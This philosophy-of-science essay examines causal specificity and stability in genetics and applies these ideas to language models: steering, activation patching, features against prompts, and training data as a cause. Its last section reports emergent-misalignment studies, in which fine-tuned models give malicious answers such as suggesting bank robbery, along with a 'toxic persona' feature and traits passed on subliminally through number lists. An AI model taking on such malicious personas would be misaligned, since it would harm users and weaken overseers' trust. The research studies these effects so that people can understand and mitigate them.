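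In the laboratory, researchers can reduce a gene's activity by degrees (a knockdown) or stop it completely (a knockout). If an animal loses a trait only when the gene is entirely silent, researchers learn nothing more from intermediate levels of activity than from comparing "on" with "off". The knockout is the better experiment for finding out whether the animal needs the gene for that trait. Baxter, in *When Causal Specificity Is Too Much of a Good Thing*, says that many gene-centred explanations come from such loss-of-function studies, and that neither specificity nor actual difference making gives the right rationale for those explanations. She seems right about specificity, because a biologist can have a good reason to cite a gene while ignoring nearly all the sequences it could have had.

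### Did genetics teach philosophers to prize specificity?

These cases suggest that specificity explains only some of the attention that genes receive. *Causal selection in context* also argues that the success of genetics partly explains why specificity seems to matter. Philosophers usually look for a criterion for selecting causes by collecting successful explanations and asking what the cited causes have in common. Franklin-Hall calls biology a "gold mine" for this purpose. But genetics has been extremely productive, and some of its tools exploit the specific relationship between DNA and RNA. A collection of successful explanations will therefore contain many specific causes, even if specificity isn't what makes an explanation good.

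Suppose biologists could in principle find 100 equally good explanations, 50 that cite specific causes and 50 that don't. If their tools let them find 40 of the first kind and only 10 of the second, 80% of the explanations that philosophers read will cite a specific cause. The philosophers might then conclude that good explanations tend to cite specific causes, although only half of the 100 do.

The paper attributes this bias to the fact that scientists' aims and the causes they select depend on each other. Ross thinks that scientists choose an aim and that the facts then determine which causes serve it. *Causal selection in context* replies that scientists choose their aims partly based on what they expect to be able to control. Once biologists discovered that some genes are specific for their products, they had a reason to ask questions they could answer by citing such genes.

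The paper's main empirical support is a study by the philosopher Helen Longino of research on human behaviour. She found that researchers mostly take up work by others who use the same approach and methods. On the paper's reading, many researchers build a kind of cause into their question. Someone who asks what genes contribute to aggression has chosen genes before comparing them with anything else. Controlled experiments add to the problem, since they typically isolate one variable to find out whether it is a cause at all.

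The paper warns against citing the success of genetics as proof that specificity is valuable, though it doesn't conclude that the focus on genes is unjustified. The warning is sound. If genetics succeeds partly because biologists have good tools for genes, its success can't show that specific causes make better explanations.

The historical claim that molecular genetics led philosophers to value specificity has less support. Longino studied how research approaches stay separate, which does not show that genetics had this influence. A better test would compare genetics with a field that has different tools, and one of the paper's own examples partly does this. The ecologists Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea exposed wood frog tadpoles to a rising risk from predatory beetles, either by adding beetles or by letting the same number eat more prey. Several measurements of the tadpoles' bodies changed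 in correspondingly small steps.

This study shows, as the paper argues, that specific causes needn't be genes. It also suggests that scientists look for fine-grained causes even when they aren't working on DNA. Schoeppner and Relyea wanted to know how animals respond to small differences in their environment, so they needed a cause that could vary by small degrees. But this is a single line of research and can't show how common such questions are.

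*Causal selection in context* also reinterprets distributed specificity. Cells usually control what they make by combining many regulatory factors, not by changing the DNA sequence. Griffiths and Stotz took this to show that many factors are specific. The paper argues instead that a gene product typically has no specific cause, because each factor may have only a few states. That may be right for many genes, but it depends on how we group the factors. For example, the splicing of *DSCAM* is highly specific when treated as one variable.

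The best reply to the charge of bias is to defend specificity by its usefulness for control, rather than by how often it appears in successful explanations. A dial gives finer control than a switch, and this would be true even if nobody had ever studied a gene. Likewise, the mapping from codons to amino acids was fine-grained before laboratories found it useful.

Woodward takes a similar approach to how people select causes in everyday life. He asks what goal a pattern of judgements might serve, such as finding the best place to intervene. Given that goal, he can say that people sometimes select causes they shouldn't, and that they could do better. Someone who derived the criterion from the practice alone could not criticise the practice in this way.

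Tools also shape goals, as a defender of the paper could answer, but not all goals depend on tools in this way. People wanted to prevent disease long before they could alter a gene. However, the reply makes specificity valuable to people who want fine control, and a doctor trying to eliminate measles may want a reliable on-off switch instead. DNA therefore has a good claim to attention when the effect is a protein's sequence, but not automatically when the effect is a trait.

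### Do people prefer stable causes?

Experiments on people's causal judgements avoid part of the sampling problem because participants can judge relationships unrelated to genetics. Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018) used such experiments to study stability, one of Ross's ideals, in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*.

In the first experiment, 182 online participants played scientists on an imaginary planet. One story concerned zelmos, lizard-like animals that might get sore antennas from eating a plant called yona. The participants saw how many zelmos had sore antennas with and without yona in their diet. The difference between the two proportions, a common measure of causal strength, was about 0.4.

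They then saw a second trial, divided into zelmos that drank fresh water and zelmos that drank salty water. In the stable version, yona had a similar effect in both groups. In the unstable version, it had a very strong effect with salty water and almost none with fresh water:

| Version | One kind of water | The other kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Unstable | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

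The average effect was slightly larger in this unstable example. But when participants rated claims such as "eating yonas causes their antennas to become sore" from 1 to 7, they agreed much less with the claims about unstable relationships. Whether a claim was about zelmos in general or one animal made no significant difference, and neither did whether it was about causing or explaining.

A second experiment, with 393 participants, tested whether people had objected to the unstable relationship only because it held for half the animals. It varied how common the helpful circumstance was, at 30%, 50% or 70% of the population, while keeping the average strength the same. People again preferred the stable relationship, and the size of the preference didn't reliably depend on these percentages. They seem to have minded that the cause wouldn't work in a normal circumstance, even when most of the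 animals weren't in it. This fits Woodward's emphasis on what would happen under different conditions better than an account based only on actual frequencies.

A third experiment used a realistic story about bone density and folate, a B vitamin. In the unstable version, the effect depended on which variant of a gene a person carried. Participants didn't know their own variant, so the expected benefit to them was the same in both versions. Vasilyeva and her colleagues report evidence that people regard the stable relationship as a better guide to action. The evidence is weaker than in the first two experiments because 119 of the 320 participants failed a memory check and were excluded.

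These findings support the view that people care about a cause's stability in addition to its average strength. They don't show that scientists select causes in the same way, and they don't test specificity, because the causes had only two values. The same design could test specificity by comparing a dial with a switch of equal strength and stability. Vasilyeva, Murphy and colleagues later studied 141 children aged four to seven and found, in *It Depends*, that reliance on stability shifts with age across several tasks, so the adult preference may take time to develop.

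Stability may combine two virtues, which Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) call breadth and guidance in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*. A causal claim is broader when it holds in more circumstances. Pregnancy can cause a blockage in the lungs by causing a blood clot, but smoking can cause clots too, so "clots cause lung blockages" is broader than "pregnancy causes lung blockages". A claim gives more guidance when it states the conditions that the effect needs. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" holds in no more cases than "high levels of cholesterol cause heart disease", but it specifies which kind of cholesterol matters.

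The distinction helps with PKU. "Mutations in *PAH* cause cognitive impairment" is true of people on a normal diet and false of people on a carefully restricted one. Adding "in people who eat too much phenylalanine" shows the parents of a newborn with the mutations what to change, although it doesn't make the gene responsible for any more cases or make it a more specific cause.

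## Features against prompts and context in language models

A language model's reply also has several necessary causes, including the text it receives and what the network learned in training. Philosophers have already applied Woodward's idea of intervention to such systems. For example, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses it to explain what a mechanistic explanation of a model involves. But nobody seems to have published an attempt to apply Waters' definitions, SPEC or Weber's biologically normal interventions to a model's learned features and its prompts. (Despite its title, *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) is about how language models determine causal structure in text.) The applications below are therefore new extensions of those ideas, and Waters, Griffiths and Weber might not accept them.

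### Features, steering and patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation passes through many layers. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, and the weights then stay the same from one run to the next. The activations, the numbers the layers produce during a run, depend on the text.

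At each layer, the activations for a token form a vector, a list of numbers that we can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. A feature is a pattern in these activations, often a direction in that space, that stands for something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or the French language. The word is looser than "gene". According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers who study the inner workings of networks use "feature" for any meaningful information they can extract from the activations, without assuming that it matches a factor in the process that produced the data.

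Many researchers assume that an activation vector v is roughly a sum of such directions. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write it in this form:

v = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and each β is the amount of that direction in v. Training fixes the directions, so they are the same in every run, while the amounts vary with the text. People use "feature" for both, but they have very different causal roles, so it helps to call d the learned direction and β its activation.

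The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. If the average activation vector is (3, 1) for texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and (1, 1) for other texts, the direction for the bridge is (2, 0). Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions while using only a few at a time. A language model then usually labels each direction.

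Both methods find patterns that accompany a topic, but these patterns may not affect the model's output, just as a barometer reading accompanies storms without causing them. Researchers therefore intervene on the activations. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction d to the activation vector v during a run, giving v + m·d, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the direction's label. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For instance, they might copy some of the activations from a run about the capital of Italy into a run about the capital of France and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

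Woodward's definition of a cause is easier to apply to networks than to embryos, because researchers can repeat a network's run exactly while changing one thing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a network as a causal model whose only outside variable is the input, so a given input and intervention always produce the same result.

But these tests can miss causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that the problem of backup causes, which troubled Lewis, has a counterpart here. If two features are active and either would be enough for a certain reply, removing just one doesn't change the reply, and a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Removing both would reveal the mistake, but even 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and larger groups could back each other up too.

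### A population of runs

If the program always picks the most likely token, then across all the runs of one model in a day, the prompt is *the* actual difference maker for the text of the reply, on Waters' definitions. "Prompt" here has to mean the model's whole context, which is everything it receives, including any hidden instructions and the earlier conversation. Runs with the same prompt then give the same reply, so if every run had the same prompt, all the replies would be the same.

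Many programs pick tokens partly at random, so two runs with the same prompt can differ. The prompt is then only *an* actual difference maker, alongside the random numbers.

The learned direction is the same in every run, so it can't account for any of the differences between replies. It is only a potential difference maker. Its activation does vary, and it qualifies as an intermediate on the route from the prompt to the reply, given the repair to part (c) of the definition. A single activation will hardly ever account for a whole text, but it may account for something simpler, such as the language of the reply. Here is an invented example with a direction for "reply in French":

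| Prompt | Learned direction | Activation | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | Same in all runs | 0 | English |
| Name a fruit. | Same in all runs | 0 | English |
| Quelle est la capitale du Pérou ? | Same in all runs | 5 | French |
| Answer in French: what is the capital of Peru? | Same in all runs | 5 | French |

Within one model, a learned direction has the role that Waters gave the ribosome, because every run uses the same one. The prompt is more like the mRNA. Learned features do resemble genes in that both store something the system uses again and again. But *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) likens the weights to an organism's developing body and training to the body's adaptation during its life. On that comparison, learned features wouldn't be much like genes.

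The result also changes with the population. If researchers give the same prompt to two models with different weights, the weights are *the* actual difference maker and the prompt is only a potential one. (The weights differ partly because of the training data.) If they give both models a hundred prompts, the weights and the prompt are probably both actual difference makers, and the definitions don't rank them. So Northcott's objection to Waters applies here too, because the choice of which runs to compare determines which causes vary.

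Both populations occur in ordinary practice. A user of a finished model changes only the text, while the weights stay fixed. A developer choosing between two versions of a model cares about the differences between their weights. Waters' test gives a sensible answer in each case, but the answers differ, so the user's case doesn't show that prompts generally matter more than learning.

### Bits in a feature and in a prompt

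The specificity of a cause, measured as SPEC, can't exceed the entropy of the cause itself. If a feature's activation has eight settings that we can tell apart, it carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about anything. A prompt of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most

10 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 156 bits.

Both figures are upper limits. If the effect is whether the reply is in English or French, neither cause can carry more than 1 bit about it. Nearly all sequences of ten tokens are gibberish that nobody would type. If a writer had only 50 sensible choices for each token, the limit for the prompt would fall to about 56 bits, still far above 3 bits.

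But this comparison sets one feature against a whole prompt, which seems unfair in the same way as comparing one splicing factor with a whole gene. A single token carries at most 15.6 bits, so the ten-token prompt carries at most 156. Suppose that a model has 16,000 features, that 50 of them are active at a given point, and that each active one has seven possible levels. Specifying which features are active then takes about 484 bits, and specifying their levels takes another 140, or 624 bits in all. By this count, the features can carry about four times as much information as the prompt.

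But the network calculates its activations from the prompt, so ten-token prompts can't produce more patterns of activation than there are such prompts. In ordinary runs on these prompts, the features can't carry more than 156 bits either. The other 468 bits come from patterns that no ten-token prompt would produce and that a researcher could create only by changing the activations directly. Whether the features or the prompt can carry more information therefore depends on which interventions we allow. Weber faced the same difficulty with proteins.

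The learned direction is an even more extreme case. It never varies across actual runs of one model, so it carries zero bits when measured over those runs, but it could carry a huge number when measured over every direction the network might have had. The *DSCAM* gene in a single fly's brain is in a similar position.

The dependence on probabilities also arises in computer science. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) defines a measure related to SPEC and explicitly lets the user give some interventions more weight than others.

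### Steering against prompting

These limits don't show how well people can control a model by either route. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *AxBench*, using two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They tried to make the models work each of 500 concepts into answers to ordinary instructions.

For the prompting method, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers put it in front of the instruction. For the steering methods, they added a direction to the activations at one layer and tried 14 strengths. They used half of the instructions to find the best strength for each concept and the other half to test it. A language model judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,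 so an answer that gets 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero.

| Method | What it changes | Average score, from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text | 0.894 |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along a direction trained for the purpose | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | 0.165 |

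ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues, scored 0.633 at one layer of the smaller model, close to prompting's 0.698. It fell far behind on the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07, so the larger model was much better at following the added text.

This is strong evidence that prompting gave better control of these models, or *stronger* control in Ross's terms, than the available directions did. Both methods were tested on the same 500 concepts, so the experiment measures how reliably each method produces the intended concept, not how many concepts it could produce.

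The steering experiment is weaker evidence about what causes a model's ordinary replies. A prompt can alter many features at every layer, and developers train models like these to follow instructions. Steering in the experiment altered one direction at one layer. If prompts work by changing features, then features are partly responsible for the success of prompting, and steering's lower scores may only show that changing one feature is a poor substitute for changing many.

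The low score for sparse autoencoders may also reflect poor labels. If a direction labelled "bridges" actually responds to the word "gate", steering with it won't produce text about bridges, but that hardly counts against features as causes. Wu and colleagues accept that labelling explains some of the result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to choose and label the features, which brought sparse autoencoders close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark. That is a big improvement on the original score of 0.165, though LoRA itself scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

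Bigelow and colleagues studied how the two routes combine. For each persona, such as a narcissist or someone who thinks life has no meaning, they used 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a certain statement. Before each test question, they showed the model up to 128 examples with answers that fitted the persona. They also steered the model towards or away from the persona, using a difference of averages as the direction.

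Their model of the results concerns the log odds L, the logarithm of the probability that the answer fits the persona divided by the probability that it doesn't:

L = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and b is how far the model leans towards the persona to begin with. The constants a and γ say how much steering and examples count, and α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. With invented values of a = 2, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the probabilities are:

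| | No examples | 16 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Steering with m = 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

With these values, one unit of steering has the same effect as the first 16 examples. It also cuts the number of examples needed for an even chance from 64 to 16.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas, at steering strengths the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. They could also predict quite accurately how many examples it would take to switch the model's behavior.

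This seems to be the exception Lewontin allowed to his objection to dividing up causes, because one unit of steering always adds 2 to the log odds, however many examples there are. We can therefore say how many examples a given amount of steering replaces, much as we can count the bricks that each of two bricklayers has laid. The exception holds only for log odds. The same steering raises the probability by 0.10 with no examples and by 0.38 with 16, so the factors interact on that scale.

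The result favours parity in one respect, because examples and steering can substitute for each other in producing the same behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues distinguish the two by describing steering as changing the model's prior belief in a persona, and examples as evidence that updates that belief. This reading of the formula is natural, but the behaviour depends only on the sum, so any other mechanism that added the same amounts would fit equally well. In ordinary runs nobody steers, so m is always zero and only the context varies.

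The evidence is limited because the researchers treated each persona as simply present or absent, they tested only small models, and their formula describes average behaviour, not single answers. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. It also no longer had the predicted effect when the researchers steered too strongly.

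### Which interventions are normal for a network

Weber's two conditions for a biologically normal intervention suggest a similar test for interventions on networks. An intervention would pass if some prompt could have produced the same activations and if the model still functions, which presumably means that it writes fluent, relevant text.

Strong steering often fails the second condition. Wu and colleagues found that models followed instructions less well as steering strength increased, with every method they tested. Steering a model so strongly that it talks about bridges whatever the question is a bit like changing a protein in a way that also kills the cell.

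The first condition is harder to check. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15. They tested three common methods, including patching with a difference of averages and rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

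This can happen even when every part of the new activation is natural on its own. Suppose that a network's natural activations for some topic fill a circle of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. If we combine the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle.

Grant and colleagues built a tiny network to show why this matters. It receives four numbers and passes them to three units, each of which is either silent or active. If any unit is active, the network answers A, and otherwise it answers B. They added the average difference between A inputs and B inputs to each of two B inputs, which is the same recipe as the simplest kind of steering:

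| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B case, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B case, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches change the answer from B to A. The second works through unit 1, which also produces A in natural runs, but the first works through unit 3, which is never active in a natural run. The first patch is a genuine intervention with a real effect, but we can't learn from it how the network normally arrives at A. An abnormal intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the same network, the patched activations give the expected answer in some contexts and a third answer, C, in others where C would not naturally appear.

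Leaving the natural range doesn't affect the result if later layers don't respond to the part of the activations that has changed. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless and the misleading ones pernicious, but they stress that which label applies depends on what a researcher wants to claim. Someone who only wants to control the model needn't care that unit 3 produced the effect. Schultz's laboratory could likewise ignore whether any natural cell contained its engineered tRNAs.

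The software library *reward-lens* (2026) provides a practical test. It records activations from ordinary runs and measures how far a patched activation lies from them, adjusting for their usual variation. It flags any change that puts the activation more than two units away, and calls a flagged change pernicious if it has at least a tenth of the effect under study. This is a useful warning, but it can't distinguish a large change that acts through a normal mechanism from one that acts through an abnormal mechanism, since both would be far from normal and have a large effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this problem by constructing cases where the pernicious interventions are known and scoring detection methods against them. It also reports a disagreement over how often interventions act through abnormal mechanisms in practice.

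Even a perfect detector would need a standard of what is normal. Weber could use survival as the standard, which doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. A network doesn't have to survive, so people decide what counts as a good enough reply. They also have to decide which prompts count, because a string of random symbols is a possible prompt and may produce activations that no sensible text would. If we count only the kinds of text a model usually receives, we are again choosing a population.

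Without some restriction, however, almost any claim about a network's inner workings can be made to pass a test. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show this for causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers look for a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. If intervening on the activations always has the effect expected from the algorithm, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

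Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched with any algorithm for that task if the mapping between them can be as complicated as we like. One assumption is that each layer keeps enough information to recover the input. In one of their experimental tasks, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. With a flexible enough mapping, the results of interventions matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time, even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

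In such cases, the mapping itself seems to do most of the computation. It can recover the sentence from the activations, compute the right answer and substitute activations that make the network output it. Weber's imaginary tRNAs are similar, because whoever swaps them after every step supplies the protein's sequence. But the proof shows only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs, so testing on new inputs gives some protection against such mappings.

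Restricting the mapping to straight directions also helps. In the mango task, such mappings came close to perfect only once the model had been fully trained, which is what we'd expect if they reveal something the model has learned. A feature, understood as a learned direction, already meets this restriction. But the restriction assumes that networks store information in directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information is stored in other ways. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies in effect that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored in another way in a pretrained large language model. The restriction therefore looks reasonable for now, but it depends on an assumption about how these networks work that could turn out to be false. Weber's appeal to survival was better supported.

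### Why features may still deserve priority

The strongest reason to single out features is that very different prompts can have the same effect. A model replies in French when the user writes in French, and also when the user asks in English for a French reply. Citing the exact prompt gives a separate explanation for every run, but if the same feature is active in all of them, citing the feature gives one explanation, which may also cover prompts that nobody has tried.

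Proportionality makes this more precise. Suppose there are 1,024 equally common prompts, half of them get a reply in French, and a feature is on for exactly that half. The prompt and the feature each carry 1 bit of information about the language of the reply. But knowing that the reply was in French leaves 9 bits of uncertainty about the prompt and none about the feature. The feature therefore scores higher on Bourrat's one-to-one measure, just as "red or not red" scored higher than the exact shade in the pigeon example.

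A defender of prompts could answer that we can group prompts too. "Is in French or asks for French" has only two values and fits the replies equally well. But several groupings may fit the prompts we have tried. The model might instead respond to any prompt that contains French text or the word "French". The two rules give different predictions for an English request to translate a French word into English, and past prompts and replies may not show which rule is right. Finding out what the feature responds to could show this before anyone tries the new prompt. Similarly, a model that refuses a request might have detected danger or reacted to the mention of a certain group of people, and the two would lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

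For this to work, the feature has to be a cause and not just a sign. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Directions computed as differences of averages scored 0.942, slightly better than asking a language model, which scored 0.929. But the same directions scored only 0.239 out of 2 for steering. Choosing the sparse autoencoder features that detected concepts best didn't improve steering. A direction can therefore summarise what many prompts have in common without giving much control over the reply.

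A better test is to remove the feature during runs with many different prompts. If the French replies stop with every prompt and the model otherwise works normally, the prompts probably act through that feature. If the replies stop with only some prompts, several features may produce the same behaviour, and no single one explains what the prompts have in common. If the replies continue, the result is hard to interpret, because another feature might have acted as a backup cause once the first was removed.

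There is some evidence that a direction can have a steady effect in different contexts. In the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, steering shifted the log odds by about the same amount whether the model had seen few examples or many. The results were similar in a task without personas, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences about finance. But the range of contexts was narrow, since each was a list of examples of a single task. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, local evidence cannot support the claim that a finding holds beyond the tested prompts. Anyone who prefers features because they generalise needs to test them on prompts unlike those used to find the direction.

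The preference for features also depends on what people want to know. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), someone who wants to make crude changes to a model may accept a different level of detail from someone who wants to guarantee its performance. A user who dislikes one reply should usually look at the prompt, which is easy to change. A developer who has to predict replies to millions of prompts has more reason to look for features.

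Researchers' aims explain why they ask different questions, but don't affect whether removing a feature stops the French replies. The feature's label depends more on the researcher. *your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that researchers use some of their own judgement in choosing and naming variables, and that others should be able to repeat the labelling as well as the code. Two researchers could agree on every measured effect of a feature and still disagree about whether to call it "French" or "the language the user wants". They could test the labels with a prompt in which a user writes in French but asks for an answer in Spanish, and see which label predicts the reply.

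## Training data as a cause of features and behaviour

A model's learned directions are the same in every run, but they can differ between models trained differently. In a population of such models, the candidate causes of these differences are the training data, the initial weights and the training procedure. A feature is then an effect of these causes as well as a cause of the model's replies.

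If every model in the population differed in its data, starting weights and training procedure, it would be very hard to tell which of these factors mattered. Researchers therefore usually fine-tune copies of one trained model (train them further on a small dataset) and change one factor at a time. The judgements below about difference makers again extend Waters' definitions to cases he never discussed.

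### Wrong answers and misaligned models

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extend this experiment to eight other domains, such as health, law and car maintenance.

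For each domain, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 other questions. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. All the sets of wrong answers led to misalignment, and none of the correct sets did.

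The starting model, the questions and the amount of data were the same in each comparison, so the correctness of the answers was, at least to a close approximation, *the* actual difference maker for whether a copy became misaligned. No single wrong answer mattered much, though, and the cause seems to be the share of wrong answers in the whole dataset. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong.

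Safety training made little difference in this experiment, since a version of GPT-4o without it became about as misaligned when trained on the same data. It made more difference in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. When the grader rewarded wrong answers, a version of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, without safety training became much more misaligned than the version with it. The experiments used different models, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the effect of the starting model depends on the training procedure. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to separate the effect of the data from that of the starting model, because the model writes the answers it learns from. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) discusses this difficulty for any learner that can change its own future data.

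Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the models by training a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, the large general dataset that a language model learns from first. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activation had risen in the misaligned copies and steered the models with each one. The most effective feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The change in its activation also distinguished every misaligned copy from every aligned one.

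The feature therefore seems to be an intermediate, like mRNA between DNA and protein. Wrong answers raise its activation, and the activation changes the replies, so the wrong answers and the activation are both actual difference makers. Different datasets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures, so the feature isn't the only intermediate. Some features may change only because of a dataset's subject matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for this by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain.

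The wrong answers probably didn't create the direction, since the autoencoder found it in activations for ordinary pretraining text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this idea more directly by extracting persona directions before any misaligned copy exists and using random directions as a control. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. So what the model learned in pretraining looks like necessary background. But none of these experiments varied the pretraining data, and we would need a model pretrained without any text about villains to find out whether the persona depends on such text.

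The order of the data can matter too. Wang and colleagues took a copy of the model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps of four examples each. Training on secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The same examples would presumably have left the model misaligned if the insecure code had come last.

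### The same answers with another training prompt

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, kept the answers the same and changed the instruction that came before them. They took short maths problems, rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned copies of the OpenAI model GPT-4.1 on them. They then tested the copies on unrelated requests, without the instruction:

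| Instruction during training | Language afterwards | Capitals afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spanish | Yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | English | Often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Spanish | Almost never |

Telling the model during training to speak Spanish thus kept it from learning to do so by default. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole.

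The same method works on emergent misalignment. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example greatly reduced the misalignment from training on three datasets, including the insecure code. The effect depended on the instruction's meaning, since an instruction that described the errors in the code worked, but a placebo with very similar wording and no mention of errors didn't.

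We can't credit the model's behaviour to the answers alone, because the copies learned different things from the same answers. The instruction is also part of the training text, so if we count it as data, the data made all the difference between these copies, but that doesn't mean the starting model is irrelevant.

Tan and colleagues showed this with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They first taught it to answer in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". Then they fine-tuned it on the capitalised Spanish answers, with "You are Bob" as the instruction. It learned to use capitals but not Spanish, much as if the instruction had mentioned Spanish. "You are Alice" was less effective at keeping the model from learning to use capitals, for unclear reasons. Without the first stage, "You are Bob" didn't have this effect, so the effect of the instruction depended on what the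 model had learned earlier.

It also matters which behaviour we count as the effect. Copies of the model inoculated against emergent misalignment could still give misaligned answers after certain prompts, oddly including "You write secure code". The inoculation instruction seems to have changed when the model shows the trait more than whether it learned the trait.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

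Subliminal learning is a harder case in which to credit the data, because the data don't seem to contain the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original set-up, by Alex Cloud and colleagues. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. They filter out everything except numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the lists. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

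Cloud's group found no such effect when the teacher and student came from different starting models. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found the same contrast with a skill. They trained a copy of the model Qwen3.6 to count letters in a text, had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests, and removed anything about counting letters or spelling. They then trained students on these answers and control students on answers from the original Qwen3.6. The figures are the students' accuracy at counting letters:

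| Student | Answers from the original model | Answers from the letter-counting teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 26.6% | 44.1% | 17.5 points |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 9.3% | 9.5% | 0.2 points |

For Qwen3.6, the control used the same requests, settings and random seed, so the source of the answers was the actual difference maker. Training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill, but it learned nothing measurable from the teacher's other answers. The choice of teacher made an average difference of about 9 points, but that average describes neither model. Lewontin made the same objection to averages in genetics.

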